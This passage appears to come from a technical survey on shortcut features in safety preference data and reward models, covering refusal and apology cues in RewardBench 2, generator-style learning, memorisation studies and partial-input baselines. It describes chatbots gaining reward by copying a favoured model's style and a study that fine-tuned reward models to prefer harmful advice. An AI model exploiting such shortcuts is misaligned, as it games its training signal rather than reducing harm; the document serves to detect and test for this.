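*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-4o, to come up with the features. GPT-4o reads examples in batches of 40 and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. For each pattern, it writes a description and a one-line Python expression that is true or false for any text. It never sees the examples' labels, so it cannot pick patterns to fit them.

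A different model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each expression matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites the ones that fail. The pipeline also merges near-duplicates, first by comparing descriptions and later by checking whether two expressions are true for the same examples. On a natural language inference dataset, this reduced 625 proposals to 172.

The program then runs every surviving expression on the data, which is split into a discovery part (70%) and a validation part (30%). To pass, a feature needs at least five occurrences, an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and a significant Fisher test after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It must then remain significant in the validation part, again with an odds ratio of at least 1.5. The pipeline also drops features whose precision is below 35% in both parts, and features that cover more than 90% of a label's examples in both, assuming that these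 are part of the label's definition. It ranks the rest by an equal mix of log odds ratio, coverage and precision, and keeps up to ten that don't largely duplicate one another.

Rerunning the discovery stages on the same inference data, with an open-weight model in place of GPT-4o, took about half an hour and cost about $3.

### Apologies, digits and line breaks in RewardBench 2

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied these stages to RewardBench 2, a set for evaluating reward models, not for training them. They did not test any reward model in this part of the study, so the results describe the data alone. In the Safety subset they found 61 significant features, including these:

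| Label it predicts | Feature | Precision | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | A refusal phrase, after a prompt about personal information | 1.00 | 161 |
| Chosen | Apologetic words such as "sorry" | 0.89 | 25.5 |
| Chosen | An apology or refusal phrase at the very start | 0.78 | 15.6 |
| Chosen | Negations such as "cannot" or "unable" | 0.67 | 10.2 |
| Rejected | Any digit | 0.82 | 2.38 |
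| Rejected | At least eight line breaks | 0.82 | 2.01 |

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) combines one response that does not comply with three that do for each of its 450 Safety prompts, so the base rates are 25% for chosen responses and 75% for rejected ones. Responses that contain an apology are chosen 89% of the time, far above the base rate, while responses that contain digits are rejected 82% of the time, only slightly above it.

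How common a feature is can also be estimated from its odds ratio and precision. If the validation set held about 540 responses, the figures for apologetic language correspond to roughly 8 of 135 chosen responses and 1 of 405 rejected ones. Randomly shuffling the chosen and rejected labels would produce a split this uneven about once in 10,000 tries, so the association is real, but apologetic language appears in only about 6% of the chosen responses. Opening with an apology or refusal phrase is much more common, occurring in about a third of chosen responses and 3% of rejected ones.

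A reward model that relied only on such openings, and guessed when they weren't enough to choose a response, would pick the right response out of four about 47% of the time. The model with the highest overall score in Malik and colleagues' evaluation got 96.7% on Safety. It must have used much more than the opening phrase, but it could have been recognising refusals more broadly just as easily as recognising harm.

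Ravuru and Srivastava call these correlations spurious, which is too strong for the refusal phrases. Responses in this subset are chosen because they don't comply, so a refusal phrase is nearly equivalent to the label. The 90% coverage filter doesn't catch these phrases because chatbots word refusals in many ways, and each wording appears in only some refusals.

The label can be wrong about safety. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags six items in this subset, including a request for a script for an episode of *Game of Thrones*. The chosen response refuses on copyright grounds, while the top-scoring rejected one offers a short fan-fiction outline. Six items are few, and Malik and colleagues checked every example by hand. A larger problem is that a model that only detects refusals would do well on a set where the chosen response never complies. The Safety section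 of the original *RewardBench* (2024) checks for this better because it also tests whether a reward model avoids incorrect refusals of harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

### Refusal language in training data

Many refusals in training datasets have nothing to do with harm. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) collected 8,650 refusals from public datasets, more than half of them from a large set of logged chatbot conversations. They sorted these into 16 categories, most of which fall into two groups. In "should not" refusals, the chatbot declines because the request is illegal, dangerous, sexually explicit or intrusive, often with no more than "Sorry, I can't help with that". In "cannot" refusals, it declines because it lacks some ability or information. For example, it can't draw a picture, doesn't know about recent events, or has no favourite colour.

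Safety refusals and remarks about what a text model can do share much of their vocabulary. A count of "cannot" or "As an AI" will therefore mix the two, and the odds ratio computed from it depends on which prompts the developer included.

The reason for a refusal is also often unclear from its wording. When four people independently labelled 501 varied refusals, all four chose the same category in only 27% of cases, partly because many refusals are one short sentence with no explanation. Refusals in the larger collection averaged 377 characters, but lengths varied widely. Other responses appealed to ethics at some length, so a reward model could also learn to use moralising language as a cue.

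This survey describes how refusals are worded, but most of its sources aren't preference pairs, so it doesn't show how strongly that wording predicts a preference label. Von Recum and colleagues also searched for text similar to refusals they already had, which favours familiar phrasing. Some public datasets have had their refusals filtered out, so developers can't assume two datasets contain similar amounts of refusal language.

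### Length, lists, hedging and disclaimers

Digits and line breaks probably help separate safe from harmful responses in RewardBench 2 because complying with a harmful request often means giving a procedure, which tends to include numbered steps, quantities and blank lines. A refusal needs only a sentence or two. If most training pairs contain a refusal and a full answer, length alone will predict the label quite well.

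Hedging and disclaimers can separate safe from harmful responses because of how the responses were generated. A model instructed to be safe may recommend seeing a doctor or add that laws vary, whereas a jailbreak template may tell the model to leave out warnings. Stylistic differences between the models that generate the responses can widen the gap. Each of these features can be more common in either safe or harmful responses. A harmful answer can open with "for educational purposes only", and a safe answer that explains general principles may be longer and more structured than the harmful one.

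Some digits are legitimate evidence of harm, but a program that checks for digits can't tell a dose from a list number. A developer who finds that digits predict rejection should read a sample of the responses before calling the feature an artifact.

### What a list of single words misses

The simplest audit ranks individual words by how strongly they are associated with each label. It can detect a word like "sorry" but misses structural features, such as eight line breaks or a response much longer than its prompt. Focus, another RewardBench 2 subset, tests whether responses stay on topic. Nine of its ten leading features were structural, and responses of more than 300 words had an odds ratio of 6.4 for being rejected.

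Counting single words also misses combinations. The strongest feature in the Safety subset combines a request for personal information in the prompt with a phrase in the response. Another combination is a harmful response that begins with a refusal, where counting words detects the refusal but not the working instructions that follow it.

Ravuru and Srivastava compared UNMASK's features with single words on CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic comments, where classifiers tend to associate mentions of certain groups with toxicity. The ten highest-ranked single words were all insults, while UNMASK's features covered six of the eight groups that the dataset's makers had labelled by hand. When they retrained a classifier's final layer on data balanced by UNMASK's features, its accuracy on the lowest-scoring group reached 71.8%, compared with 68.2% using single words that had passed the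 same statistical checks. But single words did better with a different retraining method.

UNMASK can only detect features that can be written as true-or-false expressions about the text, which mostly excludes tone and topic. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features was significant, which could mean that the data have no artifacts or that these expressions can't describe them.

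### Strong associations that models ignore

A large odds ratio shows that a reward model could lower its loss by using a feature, but not that it does. UNMASK tested whether two trained classifiers used ten features in natural language inference. GPT-4o edited examples to remove each feature while keeping the correct label, and the team measured how the classifiers' predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the features and RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, on six. One feature that combined words such as "there" or "is" in the premise with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis had an odds ratio of 5.4. Removing it shifted BERT's predictions but had no detectable effect on RoBERTa's.

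In sentiment classification, words such as "superb" and "terrible" had average odds ratios of about 5, yet removing them while preserving the sentiment barely changed BERT's predictions for any of the 13 features tested. The classifier could presumably infer the sentiment from the rest of the review. Similarly, a reward model trained on many apologies might still score responses by their content.

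Odds ratios are also a poor guide to which features matter most. In the inference data, the pattern with the highest ratio, 10, appeared in only 1% of the examples with its label. Neither classifier showed significant reliance on it, although 27 edited examples were too few to rule out a moderate effect. Word overlap had ratios of only 3.1 to 3.5 but was far more common, and removing it caused the largest shifts, of 11 to 15 percentage points. By the same reasoning, digits could matter more to a safety reward model than apologies do. In RewardBench 2, the odds ratio for digits is a tenth of the ratio for apologies, but digits appear in roughly 60% of the rejected responses and 40% of the chosen ones.

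## Whether a reward model learns which model wrote a response

A generator's prose style is harder to measure than the features in an audit like UNMASK's, each of which can be computed with one line of code, because style involves word choice, sentence length, formatting and many other habits at once. Yet it can predict the label better than the presence of an apology can. If an aligned model writes every safe response in a dataset and an uncensored model writes every harmful one, a reward model that detects the aligned model's style will rank every pair correctly without measuring harm.

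If the reward is $w$ for every response from the aligned model and 0 for every response from the uncensored one, the gap is $w$ in every pair. The average loss is then $\ln(1+e^{-w})$, which keeps falling as $w$ grows. In the invented set of 1,000 pairs, the refusal sentence had a best weight of about 6.1 because two pairs were exceptions. Authorship has no exceptions, so its weight keeps growing until training ends or a penalty on large weights stops it. Learning authorship also weakens the training signal for learning about harm. With the refusal weight at 6.1, the pairs still pushed a harmfulness feature upwards with a total strength of 62. With the authorship weight at 6.1, that push is $1000/442$, or about 2.

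A reward model isn't given the name of the model that wrote each response, so it has to infer this from the text, which seems to be easy. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that after ordinary fine-tuning, text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a list of numbers, could identify with very high accuracy which language model had written a text. This held across several sets of prompts and combinations of models.

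Testing on held-out pairs can't reveal whether a reward model has learned to prefer model A's writing rather than harmless responses, because A wrote the safe response in all of those pairs, as in the training pairs. The two preferences can produce different rankings only when another model writes the responses, as in RLHF, where a chatbot could earn reward by imitating A's prose.

Some published test sets come close to this design. RM-Bench, for example, uses refusals from GPT-4o and answers from an uncensored Llama model. For the Safety subset of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues found that most recent chatbots refused when they should. To get enough rejected responses, they widened the pool to twelve models, including the deliberately low-safety dolphin-2.0-mistral-7b, and jailbroke some models with system prompts. The less safe models therefore probably wrote more than their share of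 the rejected responses.

*More is Less* (2025) links pairing responses from different models to worse safety training, but it studied DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model. One kind of dataset used GPT-4o's responses as the chosen ones, since they were presumably better, and the chatbot's own as the rejected ones. Another kind took both responses from the chatbot and had a reward model rank them. A linear classifier separated chosen from rejected responses much more easily in the datasets that included GPT-4o, and the chatbots trained on those datasets seemed to learn surface style instead of anything about safety. This is suggestive, but GPT-4o's responses may also have been easy to separate because their content differed.

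### Counterfactual memorisation

The most detailed evidence on reward models themselves comes from human preference data. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) studies two datasets of general conversation in which people chose between responses written by language models. These are not synthetic safety pairs, in which a model is instructed to write one safe response and one harmful one.

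Their measure, counterfactual memorisation, compares reward models that trained on a given pair with reward models that didn't:

$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

If models trained on a pair give the chosen response a 95% chance of winning on average, and models not trained on it give 40%, the pair's CM is 0.55. The models trained on the pair got it right by memorising it. A CM near zero can mean that the pair is easy for both groups or hard for both, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analysed the two averages separately.

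They trained the same reward model, built on the small Llama 3.2 1B, on 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset, with each pair left out of 5 subsets. They kept each user's pairs together so that a model couldn't learn the user's tastes in training and apply them to unseen pairs. Accuracy on unseen pairs peaked after one pass through the data, but they trained for three because they wanted to study memorisation.

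| | PRISM | Community Alignment (English subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | About 1,400 | About 770 |
| Preference pairs | 57,900 | 137,000 |
| Generators | 21 models in a conversation's first turn, then only the model the user liked best | One model, Llama 3.3 70B |
| Accuracy of the reward models | 63% | 69% |

To find out what made pairs easy or hard, they described each response with 84 features, such as its length and whether it refused, and added the information that came with the datasets. A small neural network then predicted each pair's scores from the differences between its two responses. Finally, they used Shapley values, which divide a prediction into contributions from each input, to estimate how much each group of features mattered. These are the average sizes of the contributions for PRISM:

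| Feature group | Pair in training | Pair held out | CM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models wrote the responses | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| How strongly the user preferred one response | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal, disclaimers and similar behaviours | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Model identity ranked first in every column, even though the reward models were never given the generators' names. The reward models consistently gave higher scores to some generators than to others. When a person had chosen a response from a generator that usually scored lower, the reward models did moderately well on training pairs and much worse on held-out pairs, which suggests that they had memorised these training pairs as exceptions. They also did worse when the same model had written both responses. On its own, however, identity explained only 27% of the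 variation in scores for training pairs and 12% for held-out pairs.

These results could arise because the reward models recognise generators or because they recognise quality. The reward models and the users ranked the 21 generators similarly, with a rank correlation above 0.8, and the popular generators presumably wrote better answers. Even a perfect judge of quality would get pairs wrong where someone preferred the weaker model's answer as a matter of taste. Two responses from the same model are also probably closer in quality, which makes them harder to rank. Verhoeven and colleagues describe their findings as associations and say that a causal claim would require intervening inside the reward models.

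One model wrote every response in Community Alignment, so authorship couldn't affect what the reward models learned. They instead memorised pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Almost all of those users had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or their topics that would explain the result. Using a single model evidently didn't remove other artifacts of how the dataset was made.

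### Length, compliance and refusal

On unseen PRISM pairs, the reward models tended to prefer the longer and more complex response, including where users didn't. Length mattered less for pairs in training because the models had memorised many of the exceptions. Verhoeven and colleagues found a similar pattern using features extracted automatically from how the original language model, before reward training, represented the responses. The pairs that the reward models got right whether or not they had trained on them tended to contain long, neutral answers that did what the user asked. The most heavily memorised pairs often had very short chosen responses, sometimes a single word.

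Whether a response complied with the user's request had the same kind of effect. The reward models did better on pairs where only the chosen response complied, whether or not they had trained on those pairs, and worse on pairs where only the chosen response refused. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models generalise readily to compliant responses but have to memorise refusals.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion comes mostly from disclaimers and remarks about being an AI. The estimated effect of outright refusals on memorisation was about a fifth as large, and only 1.65% of PRISM pairs, or roughly 950, had a refusal in just one response. Community Alignment had almost no such pairs.

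The direction of the preference matters more here than its size. Reward models trained on general conversation learned to score refusals lower, whereas the usual safety pairs would teach them to score refusals higher. Both preferences may be reasonable summaries of the data, but a model can learn either one without assessing whether a particular refusal was warranted.

A smaller version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave closely matching results, but production reward models are often much larger. The held-out scores are also noisy, because each pair was left out of only five subsets.

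### A lean towards the base model's prose

A reward model can also favour a generator that wrote none of its training pairs. Malik and colleagues collected eight models' responses to 977 prompts and ranked them with reward models built on different base models. Reward models that shared a base model ranked responses from that model, or from a closely related one, somewhat higher than the other reward models did. All the reward models ranked the same responses, so differences in quality can't explain this.

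The training data also affected the rankings. Reward models trained on the Tulu preference data, which includes responses from a Tulu model, ranked Tulu responses higher than reward models trained on another dataset did. The bias towards the base model remained when Malik and colleagues compared only reward models trained on the same data.

The bias was slight, and it need not make a test unreliable. When building their subset on factual errors, Malik and colleagues compared taking all four responses to a prompt from one model with mixing models at random. They found no clear difference in difficulty, and reward models' scores on the different versions correlated at above 0.85. In that subset, though, the same models supplied both accurate and inaccurate responses, so knowing which model wrote a response would have done little to predict its label. How the errors were produced mattered more.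 Reward models detected errors more easily when a system prompt had asked for them than when they arose naturally, perhaps because the instruction left a trace in the response or because the errors were cruder.

### Training on one generator and testing on another

Puri and Prakash designed their data to deal with both kinds of trace. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of harmful behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. They fine-tuned two open reward models to prefer harmful advice, using training pairs in which the harmful response is the chosen one.

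DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote both responses in each of the 1,000 training pairs, so a reward model could not tell them apart by which model wrote them. But DeepSeek might still have had a distinctive style when told to give bad advice, and a reward model could have learned that style. Puri and Prakash therefore tested on 799 pairs written by a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, covering eight domains from medicine to home repairs.

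The generator wrote the two kinds of advice in separate passes and followed instructions that removed several other cues. It could not frame sound responses as corrections or default to "see a doctor" when a direct answer was safe. Half of the harmful responses urged the user to do something dangerous and the other half discouraged the user from doing something necessary, so that "recommends caution" would not identify the sound advice. The target length and amount of hedging varied from batch to batch, independently of the label.

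Puri and Prakash then measured whether the matching had worked. The averages per response were:

| Pairs | Length in tokens | Hedging words |
|---|---|---|
| Medical training: harmful / sound | 221 / 235 | 5.8 / 5.9 |
| Financial training: harmful / sound | 202 / 223 | 4.4 / 4.5 |
| Test: harmful / sound | 174 / 179 | 3.4 / 2.6 |
| Politeness control: politer / less polite | 139 / 107 | 6.1 / 4.4 |

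The training pairs are well balanced. If anything, the harmful responses are slightly shorter, which should have lowered their scores, since the original reward model tended to score longer responses higher. The test pairs are balanced for length but not for hedging.

The politeness control, in which both responses are sound, isn't balanced. Its chosen responses are 29% longer and contain 37% more hedging words, and 41% of the pairs have an exclamation mark only in the chosen response. After training on these pairs, the rank correlation between the reward model's preferences and differences in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26 on the test set. Harmful responses in the test set contain more hedging, which may partly explain why the control model preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of test pairs.

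If so, it is a small shortcut in a real reward model, trained on pairs that didn't differ in harm. But the shortcut could also be based on vagueness or reassurance rather than hedging, since the politer responses are vaguer and more reassuring too. Puri and Prakash's harmful responses are also more reassuring than their sound ones.

The main result was far larger. After training on harmful medical advice, one of the reward models preferred the harmful response in 88% of the test pairs, up from none. After training on harmful financial advice, it did so in 98%. The second reward model gave similar results, and in both models the preference spread to every domain missing from the training data.

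Since Claude wrote the test pairs, a stylistic quirk peculiar to DeepSeek can't explain these figures. Length can't explain them either. A style that both generators adopted because they received similar instructions could still explain them, such as the calm, confident tone that the prompt for harmful answers required. Puri and Prakash acknowledge that the two datasets share a method of constructing prompts and that both present harm only as plausible bad advice.

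The reward models also seem to have learned something narrower than a preference for harm. On the Safety subset of RewardBench 2, the first reward model's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 85.3% after the medical training and to 89.8% after the financial training, so it still got most items right. Claude also wrote 800 further pairs of answers to open-ended questions, such as what the answering model would do as ruler of the world. The first reward model preferred the harmful answer in 17% of these pairs after the medical training and 37% after the financial training.

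### The held-out-generator test

A developer can adapt this design to check an ordinary safety reward model. The check assumes, as *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) states, that the features that determine quality would keep the same relationship to the correct reward if all the data were collected again with a different generator, whereas other correlations might change. For example, instructions for making a nerve agent are equally harmful whichever model writes them.

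Suppose that A wrote the safe training responses and B the harmful ones. The test then has four steps:

1. Collect new prompts and choose a third generator, C, that wrote none of the training data. It should come from a different developer and shouldn't be related to the reward model's base model, because of the lean that Malik and colleagues found.
2. Have A, B and C each write a safe and a harmful response to every prompt, with the same instructions about length and format for both classes.
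3. Have people check the labels against the content, since a model told to write something harmful may produce something useless instead.
4. Score every response, then combine the responses into pairs in different ways and compare the results.

Because each generator writes both classes, the developer can form pairs in which authorship points to the right answer, to the wrong one, or to neither. Two idealised reward models would score as follows:

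| Safe response by | Harmful response by | Detects only harm | Detects only A's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 100% | 100% |
| B | A | 100% | 0% |
| A | A | 100% | 50% |
| C | C | 100% | about 50% |

Real reward models will mostly fall in between, and accuracy alone can hide a substantial dependence on authorship. As a rough model, suppose that a harmless response earns $h$ points and A's style earns $g$. The average gap between the safe and harmful response is then $h+g$ when A wrote the safe one and B the harmful one, and $h-g$ when they swap, so

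$$h = \frac{m_{AB} + m_{BA}}{2}, \qquad g = \frac{m_{AB} - m_{BA}}{2}$$

where $m_{AB}$ and $m_{BA}$ are the two average gaps. If these are 8 and 2 points, harmlessness is worth 5 points and sounding like A is worth 3. The reward model might rank every pair correctly in both arrangements, yet a chatbot trained against it could still gain 3 points just by copying A's style. Pairs in which one model wrote both responses provide a check, because their average gap should be close to $h$.

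A low score on C's pairs is harder to interpret, because C may write subtler harmful responses. To check for this, the developer can train a second reward model on the same amount of data, including some of C's pairs, and test both reward models on C's responses to new prompts. If the second does much better, the first was missing something specific to C. This test applies counterfactual memorisation to a whole generator instead of a single pair. With several generators, the developer can leave out each one in turn. Verhoeven and colleagues similarly recommend holding out particular response models when evaluating reward models.

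Harmful responses from A are the hardest to obtain, since an aligned model usually refuses. A jailbreak can elicit them, but it may also change how A writes, in which case the swapped pairs no longer test whether the reward model relies on A's style. To check for this, one can train a classifier to tell A's ordinary responses from B's and see whether it attributes the jailbroken ones to A. If it doesn't, a good score on the swapped pairs is only weak evidence that the reward model ignores which model wrote a response.

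Passing this test doesn't rule out shortcuts, because generators may share habits. In *Investigating Wit, Creativity, and Detectability of Large Language Models* (2024), a classifier trained to tell one model's short musings from people's was 86% accurate on text by other models, compared with 90% to 95% for classifiers trained on the model being tested. Those generators, which included GPT-2 and an early ChatGPT, are very old now, but today's chatbots share conventions of their own. For example, PRISM's responses came from 21 models and varied a good deal on the surface, but later work cited by Verhoeven and colleagues found that they expressed a largely similar social and cultural outlook.

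If generators A, B and C all refuse with the same stock sentence, a reward model that relies on that sentence will do equally well on all three. Using generators from different years may help, since newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely apologise when they refuse.

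## Partial-input baselines: predicting the preferred response from part of the input

A partial-input baseline needs only the pairs that a developer already has, whereas the held-out-generator test needs new responses from several models. The developer hides part of every example, trains a new model on what remains, and measures how often that model predicts the label on held-out examples. If the first ten tokens of each response are enough to pick out the safe one, a reward model trained on the same pairs could also rely on those tokens alone. An odds ratio measures one named feature at a time, but a baseline can combine any predictive features it finds in the visible part.

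### Predicting entailment without the premise

The method comes from natural language inference (NLI). To build the SNLI dataset, crowd workers read a photo caption (the premise) and wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, a simple classifier that counts words and two-word phrases, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the test examples correctly, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, which has more varied premises, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for guessing the most common label.

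In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) got 69.0% on SNLI with a neural network given only the hypothesis. This model beat guessing the most common label on six of the ten NLI datasets they tried. On one of those six, it reached 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%.

Whether a hypothesis is entailed or contradicted depends on the caption, so most of this accuracy must have come from the way the workers wrote. To contradict a caption, they often used "nobody" or "no". To write something certainly true, they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors". Hypotheses that might be true tended to be longer, because workers added a purpose or a cause. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their sample entailment for a caption about two dogs in a field mentioned "animals outdoors",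 and both words became signs of entailment in the dataset.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test set into easy examples, which fastText had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had mislabelled. The best of three NLI models trained on both sentences got 93.4% of the easy examples right and 72.7% of the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap fits that conclusion, though examples without a giveaway word could also be harder for other reasons.

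### NLI data written by language models

Safety pairs come from language models rather than crowd workers, so the closer precedent is Proebsting and Poliak's *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024). They gave three language models the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received and collected hypotheses for about a third of the training captions. They then trained a separate BERT classifier on the hypotheses from each source and tested each classifier on every source. Guessing would be correct about a third of the time.

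| Trained on hypotheses by | Tested on crowd workers | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

Text written by all three language models gave away the label more often than text written by crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 examples from each source by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's, so wrong labels don't explain the difference for GPT-4. Its text gave away the label because it reused the same phrases. "Swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, presumably because people photographed doing something else are rarely also swimming in a pool. Many of the words that gave away the label also appeared in the instructions, so the models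 may have copied them.

The accuracy of the classifier trained on GPT-4's hypotheses dropped from 96% to between 65% and 73% on the other sources. Some of what it had learned was specific to GPT-4, but much of it carried over. The classifier trained on crowd workers' hypotheses did better on GPT-4's than on the workers' own, which suggests that the patterns that give away the label in the workers' hypotheses also appear in GPT-4's, and more consistently.

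These generators are old, and a current model might vary its phrasing more. But the set-up closely resembles the method of giving one model a "harmless" instruction and a "harmful" one. In both cases, a single generator produces thousands of texts for each label, and any pattern that the instruction triggers becomes a clue to the label.

### Why the prompt alone cannot rank a pair

A developer could also hide the responses and keep the prompt. On preference pairs this is bound to fail. Both responses share the prompt, so a reward that depends only on the prompt, $r(x,y) = c(x)$, gives them equal scores and does no better than a coin toss. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, prove a more general version. Adding any function of the prompt to any reward leaves the Bradley-Terry loss and every ranking within a prompt unchanged, because

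$$\big[r(x,y_c) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_r) + c(x)\big] = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$$

If a prompt-only baseline scores well above 50% on pairs, the code has a bug, such as always listing the chosen response first.

Guard classifiers label single examples, so the prompt can make their labels much more accurate. Suppose 600 of 1,000 responses to dangerous prompts are harmful, but only 20 of 1,000 responses to ordinary prompts are. A classifier that labels every response harmless would be right 69% of the time. One that reads only the prompt, and labels a response harmful only when its prompt is dangerous, would be right 79% of the time.

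*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested several guards with the response withheld. It scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged examples that were unsafe with the share of unsafe examples that were flagged. Fine-tuning on the paper's own labels raised prompt-only F1 from 0.112 to 0.536 for WildGuard and from 0.151 to 0.528 for a smaller classifier built on DeBERTa. Llama Guard scored 0.132. None of these classifiers had been trained on prompts alone, and one that had might score higher.

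A dangerous prompt is legitimate evidence that the response is harmful, since harmful answers mostly follow harmful requests. But a guard model that relies on the prompt too much will flag proper refusals and miss harmful answers to innocent-looking questions. A reward model that ranks two responses to the same prompt can't make exactly this mistake, but it can still use a shortcut that combines the prompt with some feature of the response.

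### Baselines for preference pairs

A baseline for pairs gives each response a score from its visible features and trains with the usual loss. If $\phi(y)$ is a list of features such as word counts, and $w$ is a list of weights, then

$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sigma\big(w \cdot [\phi(y_c) - \phi(y_r)]\big)$$

This is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses. Chance is 50%, and on 1,000 independent test pairs a baseline that has learned nothing will usually land within 3 points of it. Five baselines are useful for safety data:

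| Baseline | Input | What it can exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | The number of tokens in each response | Short refusals, long procedures |
| Bag of words | Word counts, ignoring order | Apologies, disclaimers, favourite words, but also dangerous vocabulary |
| First $k$ tokens | The opening of each response | Refusal sentences, "Sure, here is" |
| Response only | Each whole response without a prompt | Style, structure and any harm visible in the text |
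| Mismatched prompt | Each whole response after a prompt from another pair | The same, with the input in its normal format |

A length baseline, which always picks the longer response, takes a few minutes to run and can show that length alone predicts nearly every label. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared model-generated outputs that had been constructed to differ in quality. The longer output was the intended better one in 99.3% of comparisons, while human judges preferred the intended better one only 66.9% of the time. A reward model trained on the intended labels could therefore have matched them more often than the human judges did by using only length.

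The response-only and mismatched-prompt baselines should use the same base model and training settings as the real reward model, so that only the input differs. The mismatched-prompt baseline is useful because a model fine-tuned from a chatbot may process a response poorly when the prompt is deleted. Both responses in a pair must get the same wrong prompt, because otherwise the prompt-only part $c(x)$ would not cancel and the prompts would add noise to the baseline.

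The train-test split also affects the baseline's result. All pairs for a prompt and its paraphrases belong on the same side of the split. Otherwise, a response-only model can score well by recognising near-copies of training responses. A second test set, from a generator that wrote none of the training pairs, then separates clues specific to one model from clues that many models share, as in Proebsting and Poliak's table.

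### A table of invented results

Suppose model A wrote the safe responses in 10,000 training pairs and model B wrote the harmful ones. The developer tests each baseline on 1,000 pairs that A and B wrote for new prompts, and on another 1,000 in which model C wrote both responses to a fixed length. The figures below are invented.

| Baseline | A and B, new prompts | C, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 50% | 50% |
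| Shorter response wins | 74% | 52% |
| Bag of words | 91% | 68% |
| First 10 tokens | 88% | 80% |
| Response only | 97% | 89% |
| Mismatched prompt | 97% | 88% |
| Whole input | 98% | 92% |

**Prompt only.** This row checks the code, and 50% is the only acceptable result.

A's refusals are usually shorter than B's answers, so picking the shorter response predicts the label in the training data. C wrote to a fixed length, so length does not predict the label in C's pairs, and a reward model that relied on it would do worse on them.

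**Bag of words.** The loss of 23 points suggests that much of the useful vocabulary was specific to A and B. The remaining 68% could come from shared refusal phrases or from words that name dangerous things. The developer would have to inspect the largest weights to find out which.

The row for the first 10 tokens is the most worrying. Ten tokens are rarely enough to convey dangerous instructions, so this baseline mostly detects how responses open. It also still performs well on C's pairs, so changing the generator will not reveal that a reward model depends on openings.

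**Response only.** On its own, this row says little about artifacts, because a whole response includes its harmful content.

**Mismatched prompt.** The result is almost the same as without a prompt, so the missing prompt was not a handicap in itself.

**Whole input.** The real prompt adds 1 point on the first test set and 3 on the second. A model can rank most of these pairs without the prompt.

Following Gururangan and colleagues, the developer can also split the first test set into easy pairs, which the first-10-tokens baseline gets right, and hard pairs, which it gets wrong. There are 120 hard pairs, and the whole-input model makes 20 errors across the full test set. If those errors are spread evenly, the model is about 98% accurate on both groups. If all 20 are on hard pairs, it is 100% accurate on the easy pairs and 83% accurate on the hard ones. The second pattern would be a reason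 to suspect that the model relies on the responses' openings, and to test this by editing them.

### Harm is often visible without the prompt

A partial-input baseline's success is much stronger evidence of an artifact in NLI data than in safety data. An NLI label describes a relation between two sentences, so one sentence shouldn't be enough to predict it. Even in NLI, Poliak and colleagues allow that a hypothesis-only model might be using world knowledge, which could be legitimate. In safety data, a response can be harmful regardless of the prompt, as working instructions for a nerve agent are. A perfect harm detector would therefore score very well on most safety pairs from the responses alone.

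Some harm depends on the prompt. "Yes, twice that amount is fine" is harmless when the question is about oregano and could be fatal when it is about paracetamol. A response-only baseline should be near chance on pairs of short answers like this. If it isn't, it is predicting the label from something other than harm.

A developer can measure how often harm is visible in the responses alone by asking people to choose the safer response without seeing the prompt. Suppose people choose correctly on 85% of pairs and the response-only baseline on 97%. The extra 12 points may come from artifacts, though the baseline may also have detected technical dangers that people missed. A baseline that uses only response length or the first few tokens is easier to interpret, because very little of its accuracy can come from dangerous content.

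Even baselines that use only a response's opening can pick up legitimate evidence indirectly, because responses that open with a refusal usually do withhold the information. These baselines also can't show how a reward model behaves when the opening and the content conflict, because the dataset contains hardly any pairs where this happens.

### A failed baseline does not clear a dataset

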